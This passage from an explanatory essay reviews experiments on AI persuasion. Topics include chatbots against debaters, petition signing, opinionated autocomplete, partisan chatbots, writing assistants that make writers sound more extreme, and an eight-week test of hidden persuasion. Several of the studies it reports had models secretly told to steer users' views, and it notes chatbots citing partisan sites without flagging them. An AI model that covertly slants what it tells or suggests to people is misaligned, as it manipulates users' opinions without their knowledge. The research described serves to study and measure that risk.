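In the coaching sessions, debaters could argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims. Their results improved by one point, which could be due to chance.

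Limiting the AI's speed and message length did close the gap. In normal use it replied within a second and wrote 294 words at a time, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way.

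So the AI's advantage here came from how much it could write and how fast, not from arguing better than a champion debater line for line. Few people will meet a chatbot with these limits, so the tie is better evidence of what caused the advantage than of how to remove it. The limits also changed speed, length and the number of claims at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. Hackenburg and colleagues have separate evidence for the role of claims. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely, and more closely than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

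The chat software put the human persuaders at some disadvantage. It blocked copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and it did not let persuaders type while they waited for a reply. A real campaign worker with a file of prepared answers might come closer to matching the AI.

This study also gives the kind of figure that *Nature*'s referee wanted, and it shows that many people changed sides. Among people who opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

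Most of the movement did not last. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on them had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, or 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

### Why an earlier review found no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) came to a different conclusion. It pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders. The average difference was 0.02 SD in the AI's favour, well within the margin of error. The models did about as well as people, so the small difference does not mean that they failed to persuade.

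The individual results varied far more than chance would explain. The review also covers an earlier stage of the technology, since its search ended in May 2025, five of its 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7. Seven comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and most of those messages were under 200 words. If the AI's advantage comes from answering quickly and at length, comparing two short texts removes most of it, much as the limits on speed and length did in the contest with debaters.

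Live conversation cannot be the whole explanation, because some of the studies in the review used it and found no advantage. One of them, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), by a team that included Chen, Kalla and Le, compared an older Claude model with campaign videos and found no significant difference. When those three researchers later ran a very similar test with newer models, the chatbots were clearly more persuasive. That is the best evidence that the models themselves have improved, although the two tests also differed in their participants and timing.

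The review's attempt to separate the effects of model, format and topic only partly supports this. Hölbling and colleagues estimated that live conversation was about half a standard deviation more persuasive than single messages. But they also found the oldest models more persuasive than GPT-4, and GPT-4 more persuasive than Claude, the reverse of what one would expect if newer models persuade better. The analysis estimated five influences from only 12 data points, so these patterns could easily be noise, as the researchers warn.

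One study in the review, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), points the other way. People took a ten-question quiz while a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human, tried to steer them to a given answer. The quiz takers earned money for correct answers and knew the advice might not be helpful. They gave the answer Claude was pushing 67.5% of the time, against 59.9% for human persuaders. The gap was widest for wrong answers, which people gave 45.7% of the time when Claude pushed them and 35.4% when a human did. So even a 2024 model could be more persuasive than motivated amateurs in live conversation, at least on quiz questions. Claude's influence weakened as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders' did not.

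Newer models and live conversation therefore probably explain most of the difference between the results of the review and the later experiments, but no study has varied both while holding everything else constant. The models' instructions may also have contributed, since the researchers in the debating study gave the models the strategy that had worked best in the 2025 experiments.

### From opinions to signatures and donations

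*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did, whereas all the political experiments so far asked for their opinions. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, a model tried to persuade participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something neutral. Participants counted as signers only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

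The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, participants also gave the organisation an average of eight pence more from a bonus payment. In a further test, participants could raise money by clicking a button repeatedly. The gain there was small and depended largely on one petition about child poverty.

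Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how much a version of the conversation changed people's opinions and how much it increased petition signing. They compared only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate correlation. Telling the model to give information about the issue was among the best ways to raise support for a petition, but it was the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign. It raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points, while a combination of all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

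Their data suggest a reason for the mismatch. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Campaigners already distinguish between winning people over and getting supporters to act. An AI system could therefore have political effects that an attitude scale would miss, by prompting people to do what they already half intended. It could also move someone's opinion by ten points without changing what they do.

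In the fourth experiment of their contest between AI and professional persuaders, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also tested behaviour. They gave participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any of it to Save the Children after a chat. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a company that had spent seven years raising money for that charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence. When the researchers gave people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor Claude had a detectable effect on donations.

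People give up little when they sign a petition or give away part of a small windfall. Neither study shows that a chatbot could change a vote, a regular donation or a medical decision.

### Paid attention, visible advocates and single sessions

Every participant in these experiments was paid to take part. Outside an experiment, a persuader first has to get people's attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* took this difficulty into account and concluded that chatbots had no substantial advantage over existing campaign methods. An assistant that people already consult every week would not face the same obstacle, which is one reason the results for campaigns may not apply to the tenant.

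Paid participants might also say what they think the researchers want to hear. This could inflate the immediate effects, but it doesn't explain well why an effect is still detectable five to ten months later.

Participants could also tell that their partner was arguing for something, even when they did not know whether it was a machine. People may resist an open advocate more than an assistant that seems neutral, in which case these experiments understate how persuasive a slanted assistant could be. But an open advocate also makes dozens of claims for one side and answers every objection, while an assistant with a mild slant does neither. The experiments do not show which difference matters more.

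The experiments also do not show what happens when the same person discusses the same subject repeatedly. Most participants had one conversation on an issue. Many participants in the contest with debaters returned for further sessions, but within each experiment these covered different issues. A ten-point shift from one conversation does not imply a twenty-point shift from two, since the second may repeat arguments the person has already considered.

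Finally, participants in these conversations heard only one side. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a *Nature* commentary, that real campaigns are full of competing messages and that people can ignore a source they dislike. Two rival campaigns with equally good chatbots might largely cancel out each other's effects.

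## How answers and writing suggestions influence people without open argument

Rival campaigns can cancel each other out partly because voters know that both are campaigning. When the tenant asks her assistant about rent control, or an email program finishes her sentence, nobody is visibly campaigning, so she has no obvious reason to look for the other side. This kind of hidden persuasion works mainly by selecting which ideas she considers.

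### From a choice of ideas to an opinion

Suppose the tenant writes to her city councillor about a proposed rent cap, using software that suggests how to continue her text. She is undecided and has four points in mind, two on each side. While she types, the software suggests twelve more, all of them true of her city. Ten count against the cap, such as that developers applied for fewer building permits after the last cap, some landlords sold their flats, and repairs slowed down. Two count in its favour, such as a fall in evictions.

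She judges each suggestion on its merits and keeps half on each side, five against the cap and one for it. Her letter ends up with seven points against and three for. If the software had suggested six points on each side, she would have ended up with five on each side by the same standards.

The software chose which ideas the letter writer saw, and she judged only those. Because she judged them fairly, she did not feel led. She then put them in her own words, perhaps adding the story of a neighbour whose landlord sold up. By the time she sent the letter, the argument was her own, and a fact-checker would find nothing in it to correct.

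An assistant's answers can sway people's views in much the same way as its writing suggestions, although people may engage less with ideas they only read. They adopt those ideas later, if they repeat them to a friend or use them to decide how to vote.

### An autocomplete with an opinion

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "latent persuasion" for the influence of a model that makes some views easier to express by producing them more often than others. The paper compares this to a default setting, which steers people by making one choice more convenient than the rest, and points out that a model can favor some views by accident.

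In one experiment, 1,506 Americans were asked to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, based on GPT-3, that suggested the next words whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society in one group and that it is bad in another. Independent judges rated 86% of the assistant's complete sentences as supporting its assigned side.

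People who wrote posts about social media with an AI assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue the assistant's side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media called it good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. The favourable assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one shifted it by 0.19 against social media. Because the two shifts were in opposite directions, the experience of writing with help cannot by itself explain the result.

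Haste seems to explain part of the effect on what participants wrote, since they were paid and might have accepted suggestions to finish sooner. The shift toward the assistant's side was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, and about half as large among those who took four to six minutes. But most participants did not let the assistant write for them. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any of the assistant's words, and the assistant wrote only 11.5% of the sentences in full.

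Few people objected to the tilt. Among participants who probably already agreed with the assistant's suggestions, 10% disagreed that they were "reasonable and balanced", compared with 30% of those whose views the suggestions contradicted. This split is rough because the researchers asked about people's earlier opinions only at the end, and even those recollections differed between the groups by 0.14 SD. The question also combined reasonableness and balance, so someone could notice that every suggestion favoured one side and still call them reasonable. The answers may therefore exaggerate how many people missed the tilt.

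### A larger test, with warnings

In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch, Mor Naaman and colleagues published a larger test, with 2,582 participants, in *Science Advances*. Dolan (2026) describes its two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on whether schools should use standardised tests. Some wrote unaided. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing, and could accept them by pressing the tab key. Another group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing and got no suggestions. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to disguise its purpose.

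On a scale from 1 to 5, people who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote without help. That is roughly 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, similar to many of the effects of open persuasion, although the issues and questions differ too much for a close comparison. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so new information alone does not explain the shift. The experiment cannot isolate what does. The suggestions appeared repeatedly while people were deciding what to say, whereas the list appeared only once, beforehand.

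The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. This finding needs some care because those participants were self-selected. Some may have already firmly favoured testing and felt no need for help.

The other experiment dealt with part of this problem by measuring the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote. Each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions came from GPT-4, and the researchers made them lean liberal on some topics and conservative on others. People who saw the suggestions moved from their earlier positions towards the AI's, while those who wrote unaided did not move.

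Most participants were unaware of this. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". The question, which Jakesch and colleagues had also used, asked about both qualities at once. Dolan reports that most also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

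The researchers then warned some participants about the bias before the task and told others about it immediately afterward, but neither measure reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team was surprised the advance warning failed, because similar measures have worked against misinformation.

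By contrast, in the larger experiment by Clark and Lewandowsky, a warning removed about three-fifths of a deepfaked confession's effect. One possible reason is that people warned about a fake know what to disregard, while writers warned about biased suggestions still see points that each seem fair and still lack the points that were left out. If that is right, Tang's hope that general warnings will protect people from persuasive AI has less support than the same hope about deepfakes.

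But this is one experiment, and it split its participants between at least four groups, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Accounts of the warning also differ. Dolan describes an explicit statement that the tool was biased, whereas Science News likens the warning to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which would do little to prepare people for bias.

The suggestions were also blunter than the tenant's. Science News gives the example of a writer who typed "In my view" and was offered the completion that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The US Supreme Court has held since 1976 that the death penalty does not in itself violate that ban. The assistant therefore presented one side's legal position as fact, in the writer's own voice. The experiments show that strongly slanted suggestions within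 an ordinary task change opinions, at least briefly. They did not test mildly slanted suggestions made only of accurate statements.

### What writers do with a suggestion

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how suggestions come to shape an essay. They interviewed 19 people right after a writing task with an opinionated assistant, replaying each session and asking what the writer had been thinking at particular moments. They also analysed 1,291 of the sessions that Jakesch and colleagues had recorded.

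Suggestions often arrived while people were still working out a thought, and displaced it. "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one participant said. "I'm reading the sentence." Writers then considered whether they agreed, which took less effort than thinking of a point themselves, and many kept anything that did not contradict their views. Afterwards they reworded the suggestion or added examples from their own lives, but usually kept its main idea.

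One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media. The assistant suggested writing about fake news, mental health and harassment instead, and the participant accepted these suggestions because "no matter how negative the suggestions were, they weren't wrong". This is very close to what happens in the tenant's letter. Participants generally felt in control because they could reject or change any suggestion, but they did not choose which ideas the assistant offered.

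One person noticed how positive the suggestions were and argued against them, but in doing so wrote about subjects the assistant had raised. Another came to trust the assistant and, after about four sentences, started accepting suggestions without reading them to the end.

The recorded sessions fit these accounts. When the assistant was critical of social media, 18.6% of its suggestions and 14.5% of the text in people's essays concerned addiction and distraction. Across all topics, people who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of writing about it, and 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in words they had typed themselves.

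These odds probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it continued whatever people had already written. Someone who began with addiction would see more suggestions about addiction. The difference between the groups is better evidence, because the researchers assigned the assistants at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about harms, while those with the favourable one wrote more about benefits.

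The time people spent also suggests that they were reading and weighing the suggestions. On average, about 31% of an essay's text came from the assistant, but people finished only 7.5% sooner than unaided writers. Bhat and colleagues estimate that people spent at least 37 seconds of a roughly four-minute task evaluating its suggestions.

None of this establishes why writing down an idea would change a person's opinion, but Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible explanations. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have written because a mismatch is uncomfortable. They may infer what they think from what they wrote, especially if they had no firm view. Or the assistant's arguments may be the ones that come to mind most easily when they answer the survey. This last effect might fade quickly once people stop thinking about the subject, so whether small shifts can add up depends partly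 on which explanation is right.

### Questions and advice from a partisan model

A chatbot that answers questions is more like the tenant's assistant than an autocomplete tool is. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues had 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, use a version of GPT-3.5 for two tasks. Hidden instructions gave the model a liberal or conservative bias for some participants, and a comparison group used a neutral version. The participants did not know in advance that the model might be biased.

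In one task, participants gave their opinions on obscure political subjects, asked a conservative, liberal or neutral model about them, and then gave their opinions again. One subject was covenant marriage, which is harder to end by divorce than ordinary marriage. Most participants used the model like a search engine, and about 81% began by asking what the subject was. On subjects that conservatives tend to support, Democrats who used the conservative model became more favourable than Democrats who used the neutral one, and members of both parties who used the liberal model became less favourable.

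The neutral model also moved members of both parties in the liberal direction on subjects that liberals tend to support, and the liberal model moved them no further. Even when a model has no instruction to take sides, its answer includes some information about a subject and leaves out the rest. If the user has barely heard of the subject, an answer that an auditor would call balanced can still change their opinion, and learning about a subject is often a good reason to change an opinion.

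In the other task, participants acted as a mayor dividing leftover funds among four services. They submitted a plan to the model, discussed its feedback and revised the plan. Participants changed their plans most when the model's politics opposed their own.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
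| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans' services | +5.5 | −1.8 |

The figures are average changes in each service's share of the budget, in percentage points. Four differ clearly from the changes among people who used the neutral model: both education figures, the Democrats' figure for veterans and the Republicans' figure for public safety.

This influence was less hidden than autocomplete's, since 48% of participants asked the model for its opinion of the budget. But the bias still appeared mainly in what the models emphasized. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference between the models in their use of persuasive techniques such as appeals to authority. The conservative model's answers referred to citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal model's referred to a more equitable society.

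When the researchers asked whether the model had been biased, 54% of the people who had used a biased one answered "likely yes" or "definitely yes". That is far more than the share who objected to the autocomplete suggestions, perhaps because this question was directly about bias. The question itself may also have made people suspect bias.

The effect was not significantly smaller among people who recognised the bias than among those who did not. On its own, this is weak evidence that awareness fails to protect people. Participants were not randomly assigned to notice the bias, and they may have found it easier to recognise in a model that had just changed their budget a great deal. Only about 100 people recognised it, so the study could also have missed a real difference, as Fisher and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues is the stronger test because it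 assigned warnings at random, and it also suggests that awareness does not protect people.

Fisher and colleagues also found hints that people who said they knew more than average about AI were less influenced, but only on a few measures. They treat this as an idea for further research.

### What readers infer about the writer

Writing help can also affect people who never use it, because they read what others write with it. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 2,939 writers and 11,091 readers in the UK. The study used ordinary versions of Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT without telling them to favour any side, unlike the experiments with opinionated assistants.

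In the main study, 1,501 people wrote paragraphs giving their opinions on British political proposals. An AI model then wrote a version of each paragraph from the person's rating of the proposal, their notes or their full text. The researchers asked participants to edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed it only 23% of the time, mostly in minor ways, and in 63% of cases they preferred it to what they had written. About half of those who preferred it said it expressed their opinion better.

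Readers who did not know which paragraphs involved AI rated writers as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on scales from 0 to 100, when they read the AI versions. They also rated those paragraphs 23.4 points more informative, and they saw the writers as angry less often and as optimistic more often. The distortion was greatest when the model had only a rating to work from, but some remained when it had the writer's full paragraph and was told to rewrite or improve it.

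Unlike the tenant's slant, this distortion need not favour either side, because it makes both supporters and opponents of a policy sound more extreme. But it gives readers a false impression of what other people think. Someone who reads a hundred AI-assisted comments on rent control could conclude that the public is more certain and more divided than it is, even if every commenter approved every word. The study did not measure whether approving more extreme views changed the writers' own opinions.

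Most writers said they would not want AI to make their political views seem more extreme. In a follow-up with 669 writers, Röttger and colleagues therefore tested notices saying that AI tends to do this, that it tends to make writing clearer, or both. None of the notices reliably changed how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own. As in the experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, knowing about a tendency did not lead people to correct for it.

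Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not help significantly either. The researchers had more success when the model drafted several versions and a trained predictor picked the one closest to the writer's apparent position. This cut the distortion in extremeness from 7.4 points to 3.4, but the share of cases in which people preferred the AI's text to their own fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. The chosen versions also had less of the clarity and confidence that the writers had wanted. A company that competes for users would have little commercial reason to adopt this method.

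Two further studies, with 8,798 new readers, tested whether these impressions affect trust and persuasion. In a game with real money, readers could entrust up to 20 pence to a paragraph's author, and they entrusted 1.56 pence more when AI had written the text. AI paragraphs also moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further towards the position argued in the text than human paragraphs did. This advantage was 2.87 points when the AI version had greatly changed readers' impressions of the writer, but was not significant when it had changed them little.

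Röttger and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that distortion itself drives the effects. But in their data, AI changed impressions most when the original paragraph was weak, so the larger advantage may partly reflect weaker human writing in the comparison.

### How slanted public chatbots are

The experiments on opinions show what a deliberately biased model can do. Whether the tenant should worry also depends on how slanted real assistants are, and researchers have measured this several times recently.

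NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested seven chatbots on questions about elections and published the results in *Politico* in September 2026. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one site that looks like a local newspaper but has ties to a political network. The chatbots identified such a site as partisan in only one answer. NewsGuard sells reliability labels for news sites, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. An answer that cites a partisan site also may not share the site's slant, since partisan sites publish plenty of ordinary facts. But a reader who sees what looks like the name of a local paper has little reason to check who owns it.

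In a study published in May 2026, Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini aligned with the political left, while Grok's mostly tilted right. The study's 90% failure rate for answers about elections combines accuracy, bias and choice of sources, so it is not a measure of slant. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained at least one factual error.

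The *Washington Post* ran its own test in mid-2026, and *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) reports that many models had clear leanings. ChatGPT most often gave left-leaning arguments, while Gemini gave both left-leaning and right-leaning ones. The information scientist Ceren Budak added that companies' design decisions can introduce biases that go beyond party politics, and a left-right test would miss many of those. The tenant's assistant could, for example, consistently favour newcomers over sitting tenants, an issue that divides both parties.

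These tests all measured answers, but they differ in what they count as bias. None of them measured whether reading the answers changed anyone's mind. Many people do consult chatbots. In a Pew survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they used them to look for information.

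In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, supporting sentences outnumbered opposing ones by at least 80 percentage points, and opinions moved by about 0.2 SD. If the effect shrinks in proportion to the slant, an assistant that gave 60% of its points to one side and 40% to the other would move such users by roughly 0.05 SD. A simple experiment would need about 6,300 people in each group to detect that. Nobody has tested the assumption of proportionality. A mild slant could have no effect if people balance it with what they already know, or a more than proportional effect if they trust a moderate source more than an obvious partisan.

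Naaman argues that even small effects matter when one model serves millions. To flip an election, he told Science News, "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". That is true of votes, but these experiments measured survey answers given soon after a single task. For the tenant's assistant to change an election, its influence would have to last until polling day, reach people whose vote was in doubt and push most of them the same way. Rival assistants that lean in different directions, as Grok and ChatGPT seem to, would partly offset each other's effect, but anyone who relied on only one would still get a slanted account.

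## Whether small shifts add up over weeks and months

Most of the experiments on open and hidden persuasion measured opinions within minutes of the influence. The second premise holds only if part of each small change lasts until the next one and the later changes continue in the same direction.

### What is left of one conversation

In their 2025 study of political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues asked some participants for their opinions again a month after a conversation with GPT-4o. In a set of conversations on ten issues, 36% of the average shift in opinion remained. In a set that covered hundreds of issues, 42% remained.

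Follow-up results on other subjects vary widely. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats felt warmer towards Republicans after spending five minutes with a chatbot that discussed how Republicans think about environmental policy, but most of that effect had gone within a week. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that the effect on intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one may be wrong, did not fade over 14 days among 400 participants. However, the margin of error is wide enough that the effect could have shrunk or grown by about half. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), a conversation with an AI at first corrected misconceptions better than a textbook passage did. Two months later its advantage had shrunk, though both groups still did better than a neutral comparison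 group.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) measured a slightly larger effect two weeks after a conversation than right after it, but with about 50 participants, the increase could easily be noise. The study used an index of how far people's moral judgements had moved in the direction the chatbot argued for. The index rose from 0.087 right after the conversation to 0.158 two weeks later. It also rose after conversations with a neutral chatbot, so the difference between the two chatbots only grew from 0.107 to 0.128.

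These studies measured feelings, dispositions, factual beliefs and moral judgements, so they don't give a single rate at which effects fade. Across the studies, some of the effect usually lasts a week or more. Whether it lasts longer than that matters a great deal for the tenant.

### Two ways of adding up the remainder

Suppose an assistant shifts the tenant by one point a month on a scale from 0 to 100, and 40% of each shift remains a month later. Two simple calculations, meant as illustrations, not estimates, give very different totals.

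In the case of steady fading, the same fraction survives every month. Call the size of each dose *d* and the surviving fraction *r*. Just after the third dose, the tenant has moved by *d* from that dose, *dr* from the second and *dr²* from the first. After *n* doses the total is

*d*(1 − *rⁿ*)/(1 − *r*),

which approaches *d*/(1 − *r*) as the months go by. With *d* at one point and *r* at 0.4, she has moved 1 point after the first dose, 1.4 after the second and 1.56 after the third, and she never passes about 1.7. From then on, each new dose only replaces what has faded since the last.

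In the case of a permanent residue, 40% of each dose stays and the rest fades within the month, so twelve doses leave 12 × 0.4 = 4.8 points. Five years of doses leave 24 points, whereas with steady fading she still stays below 1.7.

Both calculations assume the same retention after one month, so a follow-up at one month cannot show which is right. After two months, 16% of a dose remains if it fades steadily and 40% if the residue is permanent. After ten months, the figures are about 0.01% and 40%.

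In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues returned to participants in their contest between AI and expert persuaders, half of them at least ten months after their conversations. 14% of the AI's effect remained. That is far more than would remain if the effect faded steadily, but only about a third of what would remain if 40% were permanent. Both this figure and the one-month figure would fit a mixture in which 14% of each conversation's effect lasts and the rest fades by about 70% a month.

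| Assumption | Left of one dose after 1 month | After 10 months | Total just after 12 monthly doses of 1 point | Total a month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady fading | 40% | 0.01% | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Mixture | 40% | 14% | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Permanent residue | 40% | 40% | 5.4 | 4.8 |

The mixture combines a one-month figure for GPT-4o with a ten-month figure for newer models, and the ten-month figure is imprecise. The effect remaining at ten months was 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), or between 3% and 26% of the original effect. The lasting part of twelve one-point doses could therefore be from 0.4 to 3.1 points. An effect that lasts ten months may also be gone after three years.

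The same arithmetic applies to smaller, more frequent shifts. If each of the tenant's weekly conversations moves her by a fifth of a point, fifty of them move her ten points when nothing fades. The total would be only about one point with steady fading, about two with the mixture, and about four with a permanent residue. On current evidence, small shifts probably do accumulate, but to much less than their sum.

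These totals assume that every dose is equally strong. The tenth answer about housing supply may shift the tenant's view less than the first because she already knows the argument, or more because she has come to trust the assistant. The follow-ups give some idea of *r*, but they measured how much of one conversation's effect remained, so they don't show whether *d* stays constant. Testing that would take an experiment in which the influence continues for weeks.

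### An eight-week field experiment

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports the closest test so far. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a custom-built chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

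Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

One open conversation produced a large change in opinion on the same policy, measured with the same survey. Firmly held opinions or a crude survey are therefore unlikely to explain the small effect of hidden persuasion, which makes that result much more informative. If the SD is 25 points, the open conversation's effect of 0.36 SD is nine points, close to the average of 9.4 that Hackenburg and colleagues found across hundreds of British issues.

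The small effect may be zero. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison between two of them has a margin of error of about ±0.085 SD. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would narrow that margin. The effect could also be roughly 0.1 SD, but it is unlikely to be as large as that of the open conversation.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the persuasive risk that AI poses to democracies, because chatbots cannot force their users into openly persuasive conversations. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* had already raised this problem of attention, since a person has to receive a message before they can accept it. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues likewise described attention as a "critical bottleneck" for AI persuasion outside surveys.

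### Weak influence or rare exposure

An average over the whole group includes anyone who never mentioned the policy, and whom the chatbot therefore had no chance to influence. If one person in ten discussed the policy and the other nine didn't move, an average shift of 0.034 SD would mean a shift of 0.34 SD among those who discussed it, nearly as large as that of the open conversation. If everyone discussed the policy several times, the same average would mean that hidden persuasion barely worked even on people who received plenty of it.

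Evidence about ordinary use suggests that exposure was rare. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 84.4% of 625 active ChatGPT users said that they used AI most often for productivity. The paper also cites an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, in which the most common uses were practical guidance, information and writing. Someone looking for information may well ask about a policy, but one particular economic policy must be a small part of most people's conversations.

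Whether rare exposure weakens the experiment depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is about public opinion, rare exposure is realistic, because an assistant with secret instructions about one policy won't try to sway most of its users on it. The experiment is good evidence that such a scheme would achieve little in two months, but weaker evidence about the tenant, who brings up rent control every week because it affects her.

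A broader scheme might also reach more people. Kalla's chatbot acted only when one subject came up. A general tilt, say towards market solutions, could appear in answers about rents, wages, bus fares and school choice, so users would encounter it far more often. The effect on opinion about any one of these subjects could still be tiny, and testing one policy doesn't show whether opinions would shift across many.

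Eight weeks is also short for a process that supposedly takes years, and the eight-week total alone does not show whether the shift was still growing. If it continued at the same pace, it would reach about 0.22 SD in a year, roughly the effect of opinionated autocomplete in a single writing task. If earlier effects were already fading as fast as new ones were added, it would stay near 0.034 SD.

The experiment's timing may exaggerate the long-run difference between hidden and open persuasion. Any influence from the first week had most of two months to fade before the experiment ended, while the open conversation came last. If 40% of the open conversation's 0.36 SD effect lasted a month, about 0.14 SD would remain. If 14% lasted ten months, 0.05 SD would remain, which is not far from the hidden effect. The hidden effect would presumably fade too once the chatbot stopped, but an assistant in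 regular use keeps interacting with people.

The chatbot acting as a hidden persuader probably had an advantage because it always argued against the person's existing view. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the people who disagreed at the start moved the most. A small effect under these conditions is therefore more discouraging for a would-be persuader than the same effect among people who already half agreed.

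However, the experiment did not test flattery, which pushes people toward the views they already hold. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, models tried either to strengthen or to weaken people's views on issues such as housing, immigration and economic policy. The attempts to weaken a view lowered people's confidence in it for up to 21 days, but the attempts to strengthen one had no detectable effect. This gives little support to the idea that agreeable chatbots harden opinions, at least when they try to do so in conversations about politics. Months of sympathetic replies to someone's personal grievances, the case that Li and colleagues worry about, could have a different effect.

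### How much a one-point shift matters

A shift of one percentage point may be large across a country even if it is small for each person. Among ten million users, it would mean 100,000 people giving a different answer to a yes-or-no question. Campaigns pay for effects of about this size. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier research in which campaign advertisements moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, though this effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

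So "little effect" on each person doesn't rule out a large total effect across many people. In the opening comparison of a fake video and a slant, the slant had the larger total effect when it moved ten million people by only a tenth of a point each on the attitude scale. Kalla's figure of 0.034 SD is nearly a whole point on that scale.

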